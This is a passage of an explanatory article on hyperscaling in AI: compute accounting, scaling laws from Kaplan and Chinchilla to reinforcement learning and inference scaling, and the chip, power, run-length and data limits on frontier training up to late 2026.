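# Hyperscaling in AI: how very large models are built, who builds them, and what scale implies for risk

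## What does it mean to scale up an AI system?

Hyperscaling is the strategy of improving AI systems by increasing the computing power and data used to build them by factors of ten, a hundred or a thousand. These systems are mostly large language models, which produce text and code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Developers also find better training methods, but hyperscaling is a bet that using much more computing power and data will keep making models better. *AI scaling*, an overview from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,700 models, treats scale as the most important fact about AI progress so far.

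In AI, *compute* is the word for computing power. It can mean either a stock of chips or the number of operations a task takes. The unit for counting operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

### Hyperscaling and hyperscalers

A *hyperscaler* sounds like a company that practises hyperscaling. Some hyperscalers do, but the word is about owning data centers.

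The terms "hyperscaling" and "hyperscaler" come from cloud computing and originally had nothing to do with AI. In the older sense, which phoenixNAP's *What Is Hyperscale?* still uses, hyperscaling means linking large numbers of small, cheap, similar servers so that if one fails, another can take over. A hyperscaler is a company that owns and operates the data centers that house these servers, whether or not it trains AI models. The market research firm IDC set the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to IBM (2024).

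In writing about AI, "hyperscaler" has a narrower meaning. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on who owns AI chips, it usually refers to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle, and these companies own most of the world's AI compute. They rent chips to other companies, provide them to their own AI labs, and use them to run products such as search and ad selection. Epoch AI could not tell which of these uses takes the most compute.

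This confusion does harm because companies rent chips to one another, so the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest level of capability. Both pursue hyperscaling, but they rent the vast majority of the compute they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Counting only the chips Anthropic owns would therefore badly understate what it can do. Oracle uses its AI chips primarily to serve cloud customers. Google has its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind, but also rents chips to that lab's competitors, so a count of Google's chips overstates what Google DeepMind has to work with.

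Chips differ in speed, so counting them doesn't work well either. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

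### From raw text to a working model

Training begins with text, which a program cuts into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is often a word or part of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 possible tokens to turn a web collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

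The model is a very large set of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. To make a prediction, the computer converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers of multiplications and additions with the parameters. This process, called a *forward pass*, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Pretraining, the first stage, consists of making such predictions on a huge body of text and correcting the errors. The computer compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token. In the *backward pass*, it works back through the layers to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats the process on new batches of text for trillions of tokens. The pretraining loss is the average error on text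 that developers have kept aside, and lower is better. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate the loss to parameters, data and compute, are a large part of why developers expect a bigger run to give a better model.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. The model makes many attempts at a programming problem, for example, a grader scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. (This is the Jared Kaplan of the 2020 paper, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) Pretraining loss does not measure what the model learns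 in this stage. Reinforcement learning also uses compute in a way that pretraining does not, because the model has to write out every attempt before it can be graded.

Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The parameters no longer change, so each token takes a forward pass but no backward pass. A single token therefore takes little compute, but a popular model produces an enormous number of them, and the total compute grows for as long as people use it. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become a product. They have mostly kept private how they divide compute among these uses, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation.

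### Counting the operations

For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate of the compute:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, with repeated text counted each time. The approximation comes from Kaplan and colleagues, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still relies on it.

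In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass involves two calculations at every layer, each about as large as the forward pass. One works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the computer can adjust them. The other works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculations for the layer below. These two add 4N operations, so training takes 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

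The two-to-one ratio of backward to forward computation has exceptions. Epoch AI found that the first layer needs only as much computation backward as forward, since no layer sits below it. With very small batches, the ratio in the other layers rises to three to one, because the computation for updating the parameters is spread over few examples. Large language models have many layers and train on batches of a million tokens or more, so neither exception changes their overall ratio much.

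Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers at the start. The formula also ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the model's context window, the text it reads at once. As a fraction of the rest of the forward pass, this work is roughly the window's length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a model with a width of 1,600 and a window of 1,024 tokens, it adds about 5%. With a width of 16,000 and a window of 100,000 tokens, it adds about 50%, so compute estimates for training on very long texts need to include it.

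The compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately. A model with N parameters uses 2N floating-point operations to generate each token of an attempt, and learning from that token takes up to 6N more, for a total of around 8N. If the developer discards the attempt, each token takes only the 2N.

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which divide some of their layers into separate blocks (the experts) and send each token through only a few of them. The unused blocks do no arithmetic on that token, so N should include only the active parameters, as Epoch AI's database guide, *Estimation*, recommends. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses an eighth of them on each token has an N of 200 billion, but it still needs enough memory to hold all 1.6 trillion.

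Suppose a developer trains that model on 20 trillion tokens. Then

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

How long this computation takes depends on how fast the chips work in practice. An H100 can in principle do just under 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% of peak as typical. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, or about 40% of peak, a cluster of 20,000 H100s does 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finishes in 3 million seconds, which is about 35 days. The same run takes around 46 days at 30% of peak and around 28 at 50%, so good engineering of the cluster can save weeks.

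Outsiders often have to work out C from the hardware instead. According to EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, the cluster's actual speed multiplied by the training time equals six times parameters times tokens. Someone who knows which chips were used, how many, and for how long can therefore estimate C without knowing anything about the model. When OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

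Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because this avoids guessing at utilisation. Where a developer discloses little, it instead compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Its "confident" figures may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of about 31. Its guide gives the GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative figure, because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

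The formula also explains a choice that would otherwise look wasteful. The model in the example sees 100 tokens for each active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, arrived at a much lower ratio, about 20 to one, as the way to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. By that rule the same 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP should have gone into a model of about 450 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. (The rule comes from models that use all their parameters on every token, so it carries over to mixtures of experts only roughly.)

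But the larger model would need more than twice as much compute per token to run. Inference takes about 2N operations per token, so the 200-billion-parameter model will use as much compute in service as it did in pretraining once it has processed 60 trillion tokens. A developer who expects to process more than that has good reason to accept a slightly worse loss in exchange for a smaller model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this practice of deliberately overtraining a small model so that it is cheap to run.

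### From GPT-3 to late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a figure also given in the online reference page *Compute FLOPs*. For the next two years, developers mostly added parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla did better, and developers turned their attention to data. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Around that time, according to Epoch AI, frontier developers put more weight on reinforcement learning. Training runs also kept growing, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The highest estimate in late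 2026 is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP according to Our World in Data. OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 chips at a data center in Texas, as 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the result came from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, though the plausible range is four- to sixfold a year. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Among the five largest models at any time, training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra used only about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3, probably because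 GPT-3 was unusually large for its year.

These figures are least certain for the newest models. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, and many of these are recent, leading models. The largest training runs are also a poor guide to how much compute a frontier model needs. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the biggest Claude models to have used more.

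## Why do more compute and data make models better?

A language model's pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, training text and compute increase. Researchers first measured this pattern in models that would now count as tiny, and it is largely why developers pay for runs of 10^26 FLOP. A developer can fit the curve to cheap runs and extend it to estimate the loss an expensive run will reach. OpenAI and Anthropic were still publishing loss curves in 2026.

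One rough explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns, such as spelling and grammar, and a vast number of rare ones, such as the conventions of an obscure programming library. A small model with little training learns the common ones. A larger model can store more of the rare ones, and a larger dataset contains more examples of them. The patterns left to learn are increasingly rare, so each improvement takes more compute and data than the one before.

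### The first laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape, which made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrower layers. Size made a large difference. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed

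L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076), whether the model starts with a million parameters or a billion. Doubling the dataset when data is the limiting factor cuts it by about 6%. Using ten times as much compute, split optimally between model size and training, cuts it by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the largest scales, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

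They recommended putting most new compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They based this on a fit to the course of the loss during training. In that fit, the part of the loss due to too few training steps shrank with an exponent of about 0.76, so a modest number of extra steps removed most of it, and only a larger model could reduce the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the recommendation looks odd because the loss falls faster with data (an exponent of 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), but the data exponent describes models limited by the amount of training text.

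Most of the large models that followed trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3, however big they were.

### The Chinchilla correction

Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that those models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best when the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. The 2020 experiments used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and used losses from partway through as estimates for shorter runs. Those estimates were too high because the learning rate had not yet come down. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the amount of text needed seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it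 does. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data. In one method, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes with exactly that much compute, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so the best size is in between. They repeated this for nine budgets to see how the best size changes with compute. All three methods gave similar answers. Parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute.

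Chinchilla was a full-scale test of this. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against 60.0% for the larger Gopher, and did better in 51 of them.

One of the three methods fits a single formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many sentences could continue in more than one way. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

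For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties are 0.083 and 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, multiplies each by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86.

Spending ten times as much removed 29% of the avoidable loss, although the drop from 1.94 to 1.86 looks small. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4%, and 1.86 to 15.5%. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18.5%.

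These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and B = 2085.43, with exponents of 0.3478 for parameters and 0.3658 for data. The original paper had rounded its data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to skew that term by about 13%. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, which Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. The table gives the losses each version of the formula predicts.

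| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Perfect predictor | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The refit matters most for the last row. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor with the original constants but 0.16 above it with the new ones, so there is over a third less loss left for further scaling to remove.

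The refit left the practical advice unchanged and removed an inconsistency in it. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones give about 20, in line with the other two methods and Chinchilla itself. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%, but that this also made little difference. When they deliberately introduced sizeable errors into the counts, the ratio generally changed little, though adding a constant to every model's count made it drift as the compute budget grew.

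### Training past the optimum

Developers often exceed the 20-to-one ratio, training a smaller model on more text, because inference also uses compute. According to the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half the size of Chinchilla, would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take about 30% more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. The compute saved would equal the extra training compute after the model had generated about 2.5 trillion tokens.

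Halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, is much less efficient, because the smaller model would need about 29 trillion tokens and more than five times Chinchilla's training compute to reach the same loss.

This arithmetic relies on the formula holding far from 20 tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested this with 104 models, at ratios of up to 640 tokens per parameter. At every ratio, the loss above the floor fell with compute at nearly the same rate, and overtraining only shifted the curve upward. Using runs that took 1/300 as much compute, they accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The 17.5-billion-parameter example, at nearly 1,700 tokens per parameter, is outside the range they tested.

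### What a scaling law does not say

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as an empirical fit that holds only locally, because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Theory partly explains the three terms in the Chinchilla formula but does not predict the numbers in it. Theory for simple two-layer networks, for example, suggests an exponent of 0.5 for model size, while Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), why the loss follows a power law at all "remains unclear".

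Even the form of the formula is open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a feature of Kaplan's version, in which the effects of size and data interact instead of adding up. On one collection of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, and it also did better in most of the other tests. Two formulas can fit the same small runs almost equally well but give different predictions for a run a thousand times larger, where developers most need an accurate prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two large runs to check against, Gopher and Chinchilla. Their models also saw less than one full pass of the training data, so the fit does not cover models trained repeatedly on the same text.

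The constants also depend on the vocabulary used to split text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warned that theirs have no fundamental meaning for this reason, so a loss of 1.9 at one laboratory may not be equivalent to a loss of 1.9 at another.

The largest gap in the scaling law is that it predicts loss, not the abilities people use models for. Researchers have had some success in linking the two. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the two newer uses of compute, improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss, so their effects have to be measured separately.

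### More reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of problems that a model solves. It cannot go above 100%, so it has to level off eventually. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits it better than a power law:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^k)

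R_0 is the pass rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters training to solve maths problems. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

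The performance ceiling depended on the training recipe, and it was higher for a larger model. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several other popular adjustments mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Some recipes that looked better with little compute fell behind with more.

Microsoft AI (2026) describes steadier progress for its model MAI-Thinking-1, with scores rising by about the same amount for each doubling of compute over many thousands of training steps. The two findings are compatible, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared both shapes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that how well each predicted later progress varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested.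 The longest run by Khatri and colleagues went only to twice the compute used for the fit, far short of the 300-fold extrapolation by Gadre and colleagues for pretraining.

Cheng and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning on maths, their models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 1,024 attempts. One of them, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per problem, down from 3.24. Much of the first-attempt gain seems to come from choosing more consistently among approaches the model already had. One exception was BoxNet, a reasoning task the original model rarely solved, where first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

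If reinforcement learning draws so heavily on what a model already knows, better pretraining should make it more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and that this link became more regular as the compute for reinforcement learning grew. Reinforcement learning has therefore not made scaling up pretraining obsolete. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, as in pretraining, the best model size for reinforcement learning follows a power law in training compute.

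### Longer reasoning

A trained model can also use more compute on each question by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and starting again before it answers, or by making several attempts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how the token limit affects the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI models on seven benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Scores rose very little on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, or on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, though evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens for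 SWE-Bench Pro. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

The scoring somewhat inflates the two large gains. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, and in half of the runs the model was told after each answer whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally benefited from larger inference budgets because they were better trained.

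*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 19 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of inference compute and then levelled off, much sooner on school-level maths than on competition problems. When a problem was too complex for a model, more compute did not help.

Researchers disagree about whether extra compute helps more in reinforcement learning or at inference. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares the two using OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a maths competition, from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which implies that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more. One likely reason reinforcement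 learning needs so much compute is that it may provide only a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long, while pretraining provides a correction at every token.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because it started so small. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over, and that most further progress from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

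Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that adding inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it, but disputes the rest of Ord's argument. It argues that there is little data on reinforcement learning, that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference had made possible before. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The point about methods seems to rule out treating Ord's ratio as a fixed limit, because Khatri and colleagues show that a better recipe can raise the whole curve.

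## What does it take to build at this scale, and what limits it?

Scaling laws give a developer a reason to use ten times as much compute, but the developer still has to find the chips, electricity, training text and money. These inputs run short at different times. A company can borrow $10 billion in months, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

The largest known AI data center in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100e. At 40% of peak, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100e, the site could do 6 × 10^20 operations a second. It could in principle finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, in about 19 days. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100e at its Hyperion site in Louisiana by January 2028, which would cut the time to about 8 days.

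Real runs take much longer, because no developer gets that many chips to work together without interruption on a single job.

### Chips

An AI chip is a processor packaged with stacks of fast memory. A few factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the processors, and other companies make the memory. A shortage of either delays the finished chip.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Some suppliers are growing faster. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those chips had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice what Broadcom shipped in the previous quarter.

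Chips become the limit if training keeps growing faster than supply. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of new chips doubles each year. A developer can keep this going for a while by moving chips from other work to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) projected that this would last another year or two. After that, training can keep up its pace only if chip supply grows faster. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, and building a new one at the leading edge takes four or five.

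### Getting the chips to work together

During training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates corrections to the model's parameters. The groups must combine these corrections before the next step can begin. A frontier model is also too big for one chip, so the chips within a group pass partial results to one another many times in every step.

At the scale of Colossus 2, all of this has to happen quickly. Suppose the 10^27 FLOP run uses 100 tokens per active parameter, as in the first section's example. The formula C = 6ND then gives about 1.3 trillion active parameters and 130 trillion tokens. With batches of 100 million tokens, the run takes 1.3 million steps of about 1.3 seconds each, and each H100e handles only 67 tokens' worth of work per step. Bigger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size the extra text barely improves each correction,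 wasting much of the added compute. If waiting for the network lowers utilisation from 40% to 30%, the run takes 26 days instead of 19. IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects that coordinating hundreds of thousands of chips will require new techniques.

Chips also break during training. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. If Colossus 2 held 600,000 chips, the same failure rate per chip would mean an interruption every five minutes. Developers therefore save copies of the model frequently and keep spare machines ready, so that they lose only minutes of work when something fails. Meta still kept its chips training more than 90% of the time, but a much larger run needs much faster recovery.

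The owner usually has other uses for the chips too, and chips that are serving customers or running experiments aren't available for the big training run. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI.

### Power and construction

Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The biggest sites now approach a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes.

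Whether a country can supply this much power depends on the size of its grid. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but around half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

In the US, power is mostly a local limit. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, relied on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply, but then the chips have to exchange their corrections over long distances. Power would become a national limit if growth continued for long enough. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine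 large nuclear reactors produce.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI counts from the first sign of land clearing in satellite images or permits until the campus can draw 1 gigawatt. The end date is approximate because Epoch AI infers much of it from cooling equipment and company statements. Individual sites range from 1 to 3.6 years in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, where the shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

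Larger investments run into slower constraints. These were Epoch AI's estimates in 2025:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
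| An upgraded chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argued that investors would want to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next, so longer lead times would slow scaling. A single developer would then have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

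So far, companies have not waited. The same essay expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than its current target date. The argument could still prove right at the next stage, because it is easier to speed up building a data center than a chip factory.

### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more training compute out of the same chips by running them for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. The computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew faster, by about 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* attributes that growth to using 1.6 times as many chips each year and getting 1.6 times as much performance from each chip.

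Multiplying the three gives growth of about 3.6-fold a year, less than the fivefold growth in training compute. The estimates come from different sets of systems and models, so they needn't match exactly. Developers may also have used a larger share of their clusters for the biggest runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This part can't continue for much longer. For a model that has to be ready by a given date, a longer run means an earlier start, with older chips and older methods. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of G each year, and a run is stuck with whatever was available when it began. A run of L years, ending on a fixed date, then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

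L × G^(−L)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier. Their product is largest when the length in years, L, equals 1 / ln G, where G is the combined yearly gain from algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. G is therefore 4.05, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later.

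The best length for a training run depends mainly on how fast methods improve. If they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall to under six months. If they only doubled each year, it would rise to about a year. A developer that can switch to better methods or add new chips partway through a run has less reason to stop early.

If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though plausible dates range from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers bought chips faster or linked more sites together.

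### Running out of text

Larger pretraining runs need more text as well as more compute, and the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision was more optimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as books and other curated text, and partly because models can learn from the same text more than once. After adjusting for quality and repetition, they estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

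Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, some of them synthetic. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough to train a model of 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is nearly 30 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, or about two more years of growth at fivefold a year. Hyperion could complete the run in seven months at 40% utilisation. Overtraining would use up the text sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same stock is enough only for a run of 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

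These estimates exclude images, video, and private text such as messages and company documents. A developer with access to any of these has more data to train on, although it is unclear how much training on video improves a model's ability to write code.

Repeating text is the simplest way to stretch the supply, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how well it works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text. The value of each further pass then shrinks exponentially. In their fitted formula, U tokens of unique text, repeated R times after the first pass, are worth

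U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

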